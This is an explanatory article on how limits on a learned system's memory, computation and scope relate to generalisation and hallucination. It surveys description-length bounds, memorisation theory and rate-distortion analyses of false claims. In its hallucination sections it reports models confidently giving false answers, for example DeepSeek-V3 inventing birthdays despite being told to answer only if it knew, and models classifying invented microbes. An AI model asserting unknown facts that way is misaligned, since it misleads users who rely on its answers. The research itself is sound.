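# Limits on computation, memory and scope in learned systems: effects on generalisation and hallucination

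## What is being limited, and what can go wrong

A learned system is a program whose behaviour comes from fitting examples rather than from instructions a programmer wrote. The best-known ones today are large language models, which are neural networks trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a very large body of text, then trained further to answer questions. A network stores what it has learned in its weights, or parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Weights take up memory, training and answering take computation, and no training set covers everything, so every learned system works under limits. Researchers disagree about what those limits do. Some hold that a system without enough memory to store its examples one by one has to learn general rules. Others hold that the same shortage is one reason language models state false things with confidence.

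### Memory, computation and scope

The most obvious limit on a model's memory is its number of weights. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model with 8 billion weights, which take up about 32 gigabytes on disk. It was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes of text by the paper's estimate. That is more than 200 times the size of the weights, far too much for the model to store word for word.

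Numerical precision is another limit. Engineers can store each weight in 32 bits, 16 or fewer. In the small networks of Morris and colleagues, going from 32 bits to 16 reduced the amount each network could memorise only slightly, from 3.83 to 3.51 bits per parameter.

The number of weights and their precision limit parametric memory, the information that the weights contain. A language model also has a context window, the stretch of text it can take into account while it produces an answer, including the question, the conversation so far and any documents pasted in. A fact doesn't need to be in the weights if it is in the context window or in an external memory, such as a database that the system searches.

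A model's memory budget is the number of bits of information about its training data that it retains. The network's size on disk is a poor guide to this number. A network's capacity is the largest memory budget that a network of its size can reach. The budget for any one family of facts may be well below capacity. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, give two reasons: common training methods discourage pure memorisation, and language and reasoning compete with isolated facts for the same capacity and tend to displace them.

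Limits on computation apply both before and after a system goes into use. Training compute depends on how large the network is and how many steps of training it gets. A standard estimate, which Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) use in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, is six operations per parameter per token, which puts the 8-billion-parameter model at roughly 7 × 10²³ operations. A cap on training compute is partly a cap on memory too, because the same operations have to pay for both parameters and tokens. The split that gets the best predictions for a given amount of compute is around 20 tokens per parameter. Under that split, a developer with a quarter of the compute trains half as many parameters on half as many tokens. (The 8-billion-parameter model got nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter. Small models are cheaper to run, and developers often accept extra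 training cost for that.)

Test-time compute is the computation a trained model uses to produce an answer. Many current models write out their intermediate working as reasoning tokens before they answer, and a thinking budget sets a cap or target for the number of these tokens.

A scope limit restricts what a system learns or answers questions about. Every language model has one by default in its knowledge cutoff, the date its training text ends. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* lists this cutoff among the basic facts that researchers should know about these systems. Other scope limits are deliberate. A developer can train a program only on chess, or can instruct a bank's assistant to decline medical questions. The chess program uses no weights for medicine, but the assistant may hold a good deal of medical knowledge that it never uses, so only the chess program's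 limit frees memory.

### Measuring information

The arguments about memory rest on a few quantities from information theory.

- A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.
- The entropy of an uncertain quantity X, written H(X), is the number of bits that it takes on average to record its value.
- The mutual information of X and Y, which equals H(X) − H(X | Y), is the number of bits that one of them reveals about the other on average.
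- The Kullback–Leibler divergence of P from Q, written KL(P‖Q), is the average number of extra bits that one pays for recording outcomes from the distribution P with a code designed for the distribution Q.

Guo and Li define the memory budget as the mutual information between a system's memory and the set of facts it was supposed to store. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much a system's confidence in true claims differs from its confidence in false ones.

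### An addition table and a phone book

Take the 100 sums from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9. Each answer lies between 0 and 18, which makes 19 possibilities, and recording one of 19 possibilities takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 bits. As a list, the table costs about 425 bits. (A code with shorter codewords for the common answers gets this down to about 403, since 9 turns up ten times in the table and 18 only once.)

But the Python expression `[a+b for a in range(10) for b in range(10)]` can replace the list, and it takes 43 characters, or 344 bits at eight bits per character. The saving is modest for a table this small, but it grows with the table. Listing the million sums of two numbers between 0 and 999 takes about 11 million bits, while the program gets four characters longer.

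A phone book with random seven-digit numbers for 100 people needs about 2,325 bits, leaving aside the names, because each number has ten million possible values and so takes log₂ 10,000,000 ≈ 23.25 bits. Almost no such book can be compressed much, because there are far fewer short programs than possible books. Fewer than one book in 500,000 has a description even 20 bits shorter than the list. The rare exceptions include a book in which every number happens to be 5555555. Doubling the number of people doubles the bits needed.

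A string's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Morris and colleagues use it instead of entropy because entropy is a property of random quantities, while someone examining a trained network has only one network and one data set. No algorithm can compute the exact value in general, so they estimate it from how well a model's probabilities compress the data.

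The two lists differ even more when a system is trained on only 80 entries from each. If it learns addition from the 80 sums, it gets the other 20 right, but it has a one in ten million chance of guessing each missing phone number, however large it is and however long it trains.

Addition is a rule that gives correct answers for cases never seen in training, whereas the phone numbers are random facts, which nobody can infer from other facts. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, point out that language mixes the two, because English forms "jumped" from "jump" by rule but a speaker has to remember "went". In their mathematical model, a fixed rule labels a fraction 1 − ε of the training examples, coin tosses label the remaining fraction ε, and the learner isn't told which are which. A good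 learner has to apply the rule to new inputs and also recall the coin-toss labels from training.

Plenty of real knowledge combines rules and stored facts. In a real phone number, the area code follows from the address, so a rule can predict that part. Rules also work on stored facts. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with family relations: if Alice's father is Bob and Bob's mother is Carol, then Carol is Alice's grandmother. That inference needs no extra storage, but a system can make it only if it has stored who Bob's mother is.

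### Overfitting and hallucination

The generalisation gap is the difference between a model's error on new cases and its error on its training data. Finzi and colleagues split a language model's error on new text into three parts: the unpredictability of language itself, which no model can remove; the amount by which the model's error on its training text exceeds that minimum; and the generalisation gap.

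Overfitting is a narrower idea. It means fitting the accidents of the training data in a way that worsens performance on new cases. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, describe the textbook case, in which someone fits a curve to noisy measurements with nearly as many adjustable terms as there are points. The curve follows the noise and is inaccurate between the points. A gap between training error and error on new cases does not by itself prove overfitting. A model with 0% error in training and 8% on new cases has a wider gap than one with 10% and 12%, but it performs better on new cases.

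A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model gives as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, which has about 600 billion parameters, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. The model should have abstained, for example by answering "I don't know".

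Such errors can also occur when no fact is missing. When Kalai and colleagues asked the same model how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, although counting letters requires a rule rather than a stored fact. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) also distinguishes factuality errors, which conflict with facts about the world, from faithfulness errors, which conflict with the text or instructions the user supplied. The dispute over memory is mostly about factuality errors.

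A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the claims to which it gives 70% probability are true. A calibrated model can still make false statements. For example, a model that gives each of 365 dates an equal chance of being a stranger's birthday is perfectly calibrated, but if it states one of those dates at random, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

A model's generalisation gap can differ widely from its rate of false statements, as two imaginary models of the phone book show. One has learned only that phone numbers have seven digits, and it answers every query with seven random ones. Almost all its answers are false, whether or not the person is in the book, so its generalisation gap is zero. The other has stored all 100 numbers and answers "I don't know" for anyone else. It never states a falsehood, but if "I don't know" counts as an error, its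 gap is as wide as possible (0% error for people in the book, 100% for everyone else). It has not overfitted, since no model could have done better on people outside the book.

Most language model pretraining, the initial stage of next-token prediction, takes roughly one pass through the data, according to *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025). Aitchison (2024), in *Why you don't overfit, and don't need Bayes*, argues that overfitting should not arise in that setting, because each batch of text is new to the model and the loss on it is therefore an unbiased estimate of the loss on unseen text. Finzi and colleagues describe the gap between training loss and loss on unseen text, in language models that make few passes, as extremely small next to the other two parts of the error.

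Language models still often make false statements. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 language models on 200 invented microbe species and explicitly allowed "NA" as an answer for unknown species. About a third of the answers (33.6%) classified the invented species anyway, with rates from 0.5% to 92% across models. The test is one-sided, since a model that always answered "NA" would get a perfect score, and it doesn't measure the models' generalisation gap. Still, overfitting seems unlikely to explain so many false answers, because pretraining produces so little of it.

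Xu and colleagues offer an explanation of how a model can generalise well and still hallucinate. They divide the information that a model retains about its training data into three parts: the rules, the atomic facts that no rule supplies, and excess memorisation, which records which examples happened to be in the training set. Excess memorisation is the part that bears on the generalisation gap, but telling a true phone number from a false one depends on the atomic facts. So a model can learn the rules accurately, have almost no generalisation gap and still lack the bits to tell true numbers from false ones. This result is a theorem about idealised facts scattered at random among many false alternatives, and their experiments on small networks do not measure the three parts directly.

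### The disagreement

Suppose a system has room for 1,000 bits. The one-line addition program takes 344 of them, and the rest can hold 28 of the 100 phone numbers. The disagreement is about how the shortage affects the system and what happens when someone asks for one of the other 72 numbers.

On the classical view, which Farné and colleagues trace to older learning theory, limited capacity helps generalisation, because theory guarantees that a model that cannot memorise arbitrary answers will generalise. Guo and Li argue that, even with perfect training data, the most efficient use of too little memory is to accept some false numbers as confidently as the true ones, rather than to forget or abstain. Lavie and colleagues review evidence that excess capacity does not harm generalisation, since very large networks can fit their training data perfectly and still predict well.

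Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, treat memory size as largely irrelevant to hallucination, since a system can always decline to answer. They think models guess because most tests give no credit for declining. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* adds that some questions have no available answer, whatever the model's size. Another option is to narrow a system's scope until everything within it fits in memory.

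Some of these positions are compatible because they concern different kinds of knowledge. Limited memory could push a system to learn how to add but also make it unreliable about phone numbers. An experiment in which small networks learn arithmetic well would not show whether they can recall phone numbers reliably.

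## The case for limits: a system that stores less must learn rules

The case for limits starts from the difference between an addition table and a phone book. A system without room to store the table can still reproduce it by learning to add, but no such rule produces the numbers in a phone book. Versions of this argument come from statistics, early neural-network research, the study of how children learn language, and current AI development. Some concern limits on the bits in the weights, others limits on working memory or the amount of search.

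### Minimum description length

In 1978 the information theorist Jorma Rissanen turned the idea into a method for choosing between theories, called minimum description length. As *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) sets it out, the best theory of some data is the one that minimises the sum of two lengths in bits:

length of the theory + length of the data when described with the theory's help

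Suppose a clerk copies out the 100 sums and gets three wrong. The full list takes about 425 bits. The addition program takes 344, and noting the three exceptions takes about 11 bits each (6.6 for the place in the table and 4.25 for the entry), for a total of about 377. So the best theory is "addition, with three errors". At eight errors the list becomes shorter. But for the table of a million sums, where an exception takes about 31 bits, the program with its exceptions remains shorter than the list until the clerk gets roughly 350,000 entries wrong.

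The method guards against overfitting in the same way, because it adds bends to a curve only if they save more bits in describing the data than are needed to describe the bends.

Hinton and van Camp (1993), in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, applied the minimum description length method to neural networks. They imagined a sender who has the inputs and the correct outputs, and a receiver who has only the inputs. The sender transmits the network's weights and then, for each training case, the difference between the network's output and the correct one. They argued that a network generalises well if its weights contain much less information than the correct outputs do.

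A weight written to ten decimal places takes many bits to describe, and most of them are wasted if the network works nearly as well with fewer digits. Hinton and van Camp therefore treated each weight during training as a noisy quantity with a mean and a spread. Sending a weight with distribution Q takes a net KL(Q‖P) bits, where P is a distribution that the sender and receiver share. If P and Q are bell curves with the same centre, a weight takes no bits when Q is as wide as P, 2.6 bits when Q is a tenth as wide, and 9.2 bits when it is a thousandth as wide. The count is net because the sender uses random bits to pick the exact value it transmits from Q. The receiver can rerun the training, recover Q and work out what those random bits were, so they are subtracted from the total. Training minimises the bits for the weights plus the bits for the errors, so a weight becomes precise only where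 the extra precision removes more bits from the errors than it adds to the weight.

They tried this on peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. The network had to predict how effective each molecule was from 128 measurements. It had 521 weights and only 105 training cases, and they tested it on 420 others. An error of 1 is no better than guessing the average. The error was 0.967 without any penalty on the weights and 0.286 with noisy weights. Weight decay, a cruder version of the same method that penalises the squares of the weights, got 0.317 after careful tuning.

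In the same experiment, the network with the shortest total description in effect ignored its inputs and gave the average answer every time. Hinton and van Camp called this "a serious embarrassment" for the principle or for their way of describing weights. To avoid this solution, they began training with the penalty at a twentieth of its full strength and raised it in steps. The good score came from a network trained this way, which did not have the shortest description available.

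### The Occam bound

A rule with a short description is more reliable on new cases because it is less likely to have fit the training data by chance. Aaronson explains in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that when the set of possible rules is very large, some wrong ones will fit the data by chance. At most 2ᵏ predictors can have a description of k bits or fewer, as *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) notes, so few short rules can fit this way.

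One can turn this into a guarantee in three steps.

1. Take a single rule, fixed before anyone sees the data, and n training examples drawn independently from the same source as the new cases. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the probability that the rule's error on new cases exceeds its training error by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²).
2. Choose a total risk of failure, δ, and give each rule of L bits a share δ × 2^(−L) of it. As long as no rule's description is the beginning of another's, all the shares together come to at most δ.
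3. Set e^(−2nt²) equal to δ × 2^(−L) and solve for t.

The result is the Occam bound, which appears in this form in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024). With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule satisfies

test error ≤ training error + √( (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound allows a gap of about 6 percentage points for a rule of 100 bits, 19 for 1,000 bits and 59 for 10,000 bits. Above about 29,000 bits it guarantees nothing, because no gap can exceed 100 points. Halving the allowed gap requires four times as many examples.

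L can be the length of any description of a network, including a compressed one. This matters because a network with a million 16-bit weights takes 16 million bits to write out in full, and at that length the bound needs more than 5.5 million examples to guarantee anything. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) reports that many models trained on real data reach highly compressible solutions, even when they have many more parameters than examples. Researchers have used this to derive bounds for very large networks. The strongest version of the case for limits therefore restricts how much a network retains but allows it any number of weights. Other bounds replace L with the mutual information between the weights and the training set, which is the memory budget itself.

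The bound has a weakness as an argument for limits because it restricts only the gap between error on the training data and error on new cases, and both errors can be high. The rule "Always answer 7" is very short and has a small gap, as did Hinton and van Camp's useless network. The bound is also only an upper limit, so a rule with a long description may still generalise well. It covers only new cases from the same source as the training data.

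Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, looked for a measure of description length that works on networks too large to describe directly. In their scheme, a sender transmits only the labels of the training images, in 40 blocks of growing size. After each block, sender and receiver train the same network on everything sent so far and use its predictions to encode the next block, so well-predicted labels take few bits. The measure is the total number of bits sent minus the number the finished network would need to encode the same labels, and it represents the model's share of the message. Across 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, this measure had a correlation of 0.92 with the generalisation gap. An older estimate of the information in the weights had a correlation of at most 0.25.

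That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because the measure is quite close to a generalisation gap by construction. Each block is new to the network that encodes it, so the total adds up the network's errors on unseen images at successive stages of training. Subtracting the final training error then gives the measure. Yang and colleagues also prove that this measure is, on average, at least as large as a description of the trained weights, but their proof relies on a condition that fails under strong memorisation, the case that matters most here.

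### Starting small

Other research concerns working memory, the recent input that a learner can use at once. In a language model this corresponds to the context window, and limiting it does not free space in the weights. The psychologist Elissa Newport proposed in the 1980s that children may learn languages well partly because they take in so little at a time.

Jeffrey Elman tested a version of this in *Learning and development in neural networks: the importance of starting small* (1993). He trained a recurrent network, which reads one word at a time and keeps a summary of the earlier words, to predict the next word in an artificial language with relative clauses. In a sentence such as "The dogs that the boy sees run", the network has to match "run" to "dogs" across four other words. The network failed when it had the full language and its full memory from the beginning. It succeeded when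 Elman wiped its summary after every three or four words at first and then lengthened the interval in stages. It also succeeded with its full memory when he began with simple sentences and added complex ones later. Elman argued that a short memory keeps long sentences from confusing the network while it learns the basic word classes and agreement from short stretches.

Douglas Rohde and David Plaut could not reproduce the benefit of starting small in *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence* (1999). Their recurrent networks learned similar languages without any restriction at the start. When they made the languages more like English by limiting which words could go together based on meaning, starting small made learning worse.

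More recent research has used transformers, the type of network behind current language models, trained on roughly as many words as a child hears. *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) reports that studies that ordered the text from simple to complex found no consistent benefit. Its own experiment used a memory for earlier words that faded at a fixed rate throughout training. The models learned language better but predicted people's reading times less accurately. This is some evidence that a permanent limit helps learning, but it doesn't support Elman's claim that memory should start small and grow.

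*What is the Best Sequence Length for BABYLM?* (2025) separates two explanations that Elman's experiment did not distinguish. Learners may benefit from a gradual increase in difficulty, or limited memory may make them group words into larger units that they can store and reuse. Only the second explanation supports the case for limits, because a teacher can increase difficulty gradually without limiting the learner's memory.

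### Limits on computation

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian gave the standard account of limited computation in *Provably bounded-optimal agents* (1995). A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that can run on the same machine would do better, on average, in the same environment. A chess program that always found the best move would be useless if it took a year per move. The bounded-optimal program for a phone plays weaker moves so that it can finish each one within a limit of, say, one second.

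Under this definition, whether a rule is better than memorising depends on whether memory or time is scarcer. The better program works out 7 × 8 by repeated addition when memory is scarce and time is plentiful, but stores the multiplication table when the reverse is true. So a limit on computation can push a system towards memorising, which is the opposite of what a limit on memory should do.

Zhou, Nagy and colleagues (2026), in *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning*, built a model of human learning that limits the two separately. It represents a melody as a short program, such as "go up three steps from D", and looks for the program with the lowest value of

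wrong notes + β × length of the program

where β is the price of memory. This is a trade-off between accuracy and storage of the kind that a rate-distortion function describes. Finding a good program takes computation, so a search budget limits how many candidates the model can consider, and a backtracking budget limits how far it can revise what it has already settled on. If it hears D, E, F, B, it may settle on a rising run with one wrong note. When more Bs follow, it can switch to a shorter run and a repeated B, but only if it has enough of the backtracking budget left.

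The model keeps useful pieces of program in two libraries, one for the current melody and one for all melodies. Referring to a stored piece takes fewer bits than spelling it out, so what the model has already learned affects which patterns it can later store in few bits. In 100 simulation runs, it had the lowest combined total of memory use and error on both training melodies and new ones. Models that stored only repeated strings of notes did worse, and a fixed grammar with no library did worst. When Zhou and colleagues raised β from 1 to 10, every model used less memory and became less accurate, and the advantage of having two libraries over one disappeared. They also tested people, whose mistakes in recalling melodies tended to be simplifications.

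In the simulations, a learner with limited memory does best if it stores reusable parts, although a severe enough shortage removes some of the benefit. But the simulations compare different ways of using a limited memory, so they do not show that a learner with less memory generalises better than the same learner with more.

### The cognitive core

Andrej Karpathy, a former researcher at OpenAI and Tesla, has proposed something similar for language models. In Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), he said pretraining does two unrelated things. It fills a model with knowledge, and it builds up general procedures for solving problems. He would like to keep the procedures, which he calls the cognitive core, and remove much of the knowledge, because he thinks models rely on what they have memorised and so do badly at tasks unlike anything on the internet. He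 pointed out that a language model can recite a random string after one or two training passes, which no person can do. He thinks people's poorer memory is useful because it makes them look for patterns.

Karpathy guessed that a good core might need about a billion parameters, compared with around a trillion in the leading models of the time. He thinks those models are so large because most internet text is very poor, and most of their capacity goes into remembering it. His core would keep a basic stock of knowledge, because a model that had to look up everything could not think. The Decoder's *AI models might need to scale down to scale up again* reports an earlier version of the prediction, in which large models are needed for now because they can help rewrite the training text into a better form.

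A calculation by Patel helps explain why one might move facts out of the weights. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 has about 0.07 bits of weights for each token of its training text, but it uses about 320 kilobytes of working memory for each token in its context window, roughly 35 million times as much. Karpathy compared the weights to a hazy memory of something read a year ago, whereas a document in the context window is directly available to the model.

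The essay *A Technique of Pure Reason* made much the same proposal a few weeks before the term "cognitive core" became popular. It suggests that the parameters devoted to facts may harm generalisation, but acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to train a capable model that doesn't also memorise a great deal. Goedecke, in *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, doubts that reasoning can be separated from memorisation. People learn a technique from particular examples, and removing every trace of those examples may remove the technique too. Good reasoning may also need broad abstractions that don't fit into a small network.

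Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) propose a more detailed plan in *Position: General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*. They would first train a model by trial and error on artificial tasks with a small vocabulary, so that it has few facts to memorise and must learn to reason. The model would then work with a small context window, because each additional token is another chance to pick up an accidental correlation. It would keep facts in an external memory, which it would learn to read from and write to repeatedly as it worked.

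They gave six language models from 2024 simple tasks in two obscure programming languages, with the rules and some examples in the prompt. Average accuracy was about 12% in one language and 29% in the other, though such tasks are easy for these models in Python. These results suggest poor transfer, but not that less memory would help. In one of the languages, Befunge, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model printed two-letter words correctly 92% of the time after one example, compared with 19% for the 8-billion-parameter version.

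In another experiment, Han and colleagues trained a small model to pick out perpendicular vectors. When it learned first from questions with answers and then by trial and error, it scored 100% on the training questions and 80% on new ones. When it learned by trial and error alone, it scored 94% and 93%. The training method therefore greatly changed the generalisation gap, even though the network stayed the same size. The small window and the external memory remain hypotheses. Han and colleagues also acknowledge the view that knowledge and reasoning may be inseparable. For example, someone who pours very hot coffee into a porcelain cup rather than a metal one may be reasoning about heat or may just remember what people usually do.

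### Predictions

Each version of the view makes a prediction that an experiment could contradict.

| Version | What is limited | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum description length | Bits needed to describe the trained model | Among models with equal training error, those with shorter descriptions tend to do better on new cases |
| Hinton and van Camp's noisy weights | Information in each weight | When examples are few, a moderate penalty on information lowers error on new cases |
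| Elman's starting small | Working memory early in training | A network whose memory starts short and grows learns complex grammar better than one with full memory throughout |
| Bounded optimality | Memory and computation | Scarce memory favours rules, and scarce computation favours stored answers |
| Karpathy's cognitive core | Facts in the weights | A model of about a billion parameters can reason well, does worse on tests of factual knowledge, and looks up what it lacks |
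| Han and colleagues' plan | Context window and facts in the weights | Reasoning learned on artificial tasks transfers to a new subject once the facts are in the external memory |

Only Karpathy's proposal includes a prediction about hallucination. He expects the small model to recognise when it doesn't know a fact and search for it. But a model can do that only if it can tell the facts it has stored from the ones it hasn't, and Guo and Li argue that a shortage of memory damages this ability.

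## The case against limits on memory: they produce false facts

The aim of ordinary classification is to do well on new cases, not to recall specific facts. Even so, Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that a system has to memorise some individual examples, because data about the world contain many rare kinds of thing.

### Rare cases

Suppose a developer trains a program on n photographs to recognise birds, and only one shows an owl from below. Memorising that photograph will help the program recognise others like it if such pictures make up about one in n of all bird pictures, but will gain almost nothing if they are far rarer. A single example isn't enough to determine which is the case, so the program can't get the benefit of the useful one-off examples without memorising the useless ones too.

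Feldman turns this into a bound. Any learner's expected error is at least

best achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of one-off training examples that it gets wrong)

where τ₁ is the average frequency of a kind of thing, given that it turned up exactly once in training. His example has 50,000 kinds, whose frequencies follow Zipf's law (the second most common is half as frequent as the most common, the third a third as frequent, and so on), and 50,000 training examples. About 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind. With ten equally common classes, the best achievable error is about 15%, and a learner that doesn't fit the one-off examples does about 7 percentage points worse.

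The argument for memorising also applies to some wrong labels. If a one-off example has the wrong label, the learner has nothing to correct it with, so the label is still its best guess. When there are many similar examples, they show that the label is wrong, and memorising it does harm. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, adds that memorising can hurt when wrong labels are common, and that it is unclear how far such theorems apply to typical datasets.

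Feldman counts a label as memorised if the model is much more likely to get it right when trained on that example than when trained without it. The average of this difference in probability over the training set equals the expected generalisation gap. On data with many rare kinds of example, a wide gap therefore comes partly from the memorising needed for low error, and a learner that narrows the gap by memorising less may do worse on new cases.

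Feldman's evidence comes partly from differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much any one example can affect the model. He cites models that classified 82.7% of house-number photographs correctly when trained with differential privacy, and 92.8% when trained without it. These methods also add random noise, which may explain part of the loss. Feldman expects such limits to reduce accuracy most on rare groups, because common groups have plenty of other examples. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that a model can also combine memorised rare cases to handle new ones.

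Feldman's theorem shows that a learner short of memory makes more errors, but it doesn't predict what kind. A language model short of memory could in principle say "I don't know" about rare things.

### Judging facts as membership testing

Guo and Li study a system that receives a claim, such as "Alice's number is 5550142", and returns a confidence between 0 and 1. They assume that the true claims are a random selection from a far larger set of plausible ones, that all the others are false, and that the system saw every true claim in training, with no errors in the data. Under these assumptions, any mistakes must come from a shortage of memory, because a system with enough memory could accept every claim it had seen and reject the rest.

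Computer scientists call this task membership testing, and a standard tool for it is the Bloom filter, a row of bits that all start at 0, introduced in 1970. To store an item, a program runs it through several hash functions, which turn any text into seemingly random positions in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To check an item, the program computes its positions and answers "yes" if they all hold a 1. The filter never misses a stored item, but it can accept one that was never stored if other items have already set all of its positions to 1. With 10 bits per stored item, a well-tuned Bloom filter wrongly accepts about 1 in 120 of the items that were never stored. When possible items vastly outnumber stored ones, no filter of that size that accepts every stored item can get this rate below about 1 in 1,024.

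The phone book shows where that limit comes from. Recording one person's number exactly, out of ten million possible numbers, takes 23.25 bits. A filter that accepts every true number in effect keeps a shortlist, for each person, of the numbers that pass as true. Picking the right number from a shortlist of 9,766 would take another log₂ 9,766 ≈ 13.25 bits, so the filter must already hold the other 10. Conversely, a filter with 10 bits per person can't have shorter shortlists on average, so its false-positive rate at perfect recall is at least 2⁻¹⁰ = 1/1,024. Each extra bit per person halves the shortlist, and narrowing it to one number takes the full 23.25 bits.

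Guo and Li's theorem extends this from yes-or-no answers to any confidence scores. Write μ_K for the distribution of scores that the system gives to facts and μ_N for the distribution it gives to non-facts. As facts become a vanishing share of all plausible claims,

fewest bits per fact = smallest value of KL(μ_K ‖ μ_N)

where one takes the smallest value over all pairs of distributions that keep the errors on facts and on non-facts below chosen levels. Information theorists call a result of this kind a rate-distortion theorem, because it relates the number of bits stored (the rate) to the errors that follow (the distortion). The reason for the formula is that a system with no memory of the facts has to score them like any other claim. The bits are what it takes to move the facts' scores away from that default. For a filter that accepts every fact and a fraction ε of non-facts, the divergence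 is log₂(1/ε), which is 10 bits when ε is 1/1,024.

They also prove that a system can reach this limit. For yes-or-no answers, they construct a filter that reaches it by solving random equations, but the filter is too slow to be practical.

### Why the optimal system accepts falsehoods

The theorem gives how much memory each level of error requires. How a system should use its bits depends on the scoring rule. Guo and Li use log-loss, which is closely related to the penalty that language models minimise in training. A system that gives a claim confidence x receives a loss of −ln x if the claim is true and −ln(1 − x) if it is false.

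Take 1,000 bits for the 100 phone numbers, count true and false claims equally, and compare two ways of using the memory.

An abstaining system could use 907 bits to store 39 of the numbers exactly and the remaining 93 bits to record which 39 people they belong to. It would make no mistakes about those people. For the other 61, it would give every claim a confidence of 50%, which amounts to "I don't know" and results in a loss of 0.69 per claim. Its average loss would be about 0.42 on true claims and 0.42 on false ones, for a total of 0.85.

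A shortlist system uses 10 bits for each person. It gives 99.9% confidence to every number on the person's shortlist and zero to all others. Its loss is 0.001 on a true claim and 6.9 on a false claim that is on the shortlist. Only one false claim in 1,024 is on a shortlist, so the average loss on false claims is 0.007. The system's total loss is 0.008, about a hundredth of the abstaining system's.

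Guo and Li prove that under log-loss the best system always has this shape. It gives all the facts a single confidence x\*, gives the same x\* to a fraction q\* of the non-facts, and gives the remaining non-facts zero. If ε_K and ε_N are the average losses on facts and non-facts, then

x\* = e^(−ε_K)  q\* = ε_N / (−ln(1 − x\*))  bits per fact = log₂(1/q\*)

The memory limit alone determines what share of false claims the system treats exactly like facts. Forgetting some facts, or giving doubtful claims an intermediate score, would use the same bits less efficiently.

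The system's confidence, though, depends on weighting true and false claims equally. If only one claim in ten million were true, as when someone tries numbers at random, the best score for each number on a shortlist would be about 1 in 9,800. The system still couldn't tell the true number from the false ones, but it would no longer be confident about any of them.

Judging claims is a different task from answering questions. If asked for Alice's number, the shortlist system would have to pick one of 9,766 at random, while the abstaining system would give correct numbers for 39 people and no false ones. Abstention is possible for a phone book of this size, and it is better for a directory service. Guo and Li's claim that no system with a fixed budget can avoid falsehoods concerns a set of possible claims that grows without end. As phone numbers get longer, storing one exactly takes more bits,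 but a shortlist with a false-positive rate of 1/1,024 still takes 10 bits.

### Random strings and ISBNs

Guo and Li tested whether networks trained with log-loss end up near this optimum. They drew 15,145 random strings of 15 letters to serve as facts, and trained small transformers to give these strings high scores and all other strings low ones. The networks had 8,767, 15,145 or 33,085 parameters, about 0.6 to 2.2 per fact. Most non-facts scored near zero, but some scored as high as some of the facts, as the theorem predicts. The divergence between the two sets of scores was only about 12% above the theoretical minimum for the errors the networks made. When Guo and Li gave facts more weight in training, the networks recalled them better but also accepted many more false strings. When they gave facts little weight, both sets of scores spread out, which the theorem does not predict.

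They then reduced the number of possible strings until the facts made up 0.3%, 3% or 30% of them. With equal weights and facts at 0.3%, the theoretical minimum was 1.6 bits per string. An optimal system with that much memory would accept a third of all false strings. At 30%, the networks used 40% to 45% more memory than the minimum, so the theory describes them less well when facts are common.

The other test used Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained language model with about 2 billion parameters. Guo and Li trained it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a network's weights and trains small added matrices. Some runs used 10,000 random 13-digit codes as the facts, and others used 10,000 real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. In all twelve runs the divergence was 14% to 22% above the minimum, and the results were no better for real ISBNs than for random codes. Pretraining made the model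 learn faster but did not improve the final trade-off. In one ISBN run the model stored about 3.4 bits per book. Even an optimal system storing that much would accept about 9% of false ISBNs.

This is weaker evidence about real-world facts than it may seem. Guo and Li gave the false ISBNs real prefixes and valid check digits, so the model couldn't use the most obvious regularities in ISBNs to reject them, and the task was close to a test on random digits.

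### Facts seen but stored imperfectly

Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, look at answering questions instead of judging claims. There are N questions, each with K possible answers, and chance decides which answer is right. The system sees the answers to M of the questions, stores B bits about them, and then has to answer a question drawn from all N. It can fail because it never saw the fact, or because it saw the fact but stored it imperfectly. Their theorem separates these two causes:

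error ≥ (M/N) × δ\*(B/M) + (1 − M/N) × (1 − 1/K)

The part after the plus sign is the error from guessing about facts the system never saw. In the other part, δ\*(r) is the lowest possible error on facts it did see, when it has r bits for each. To find δ\*, one inverts the rate-distortion function, which gives the fewest bits per fact that keep the error down to D:

R(D) = log₂ K − h(D) − D log₂(K − 1)

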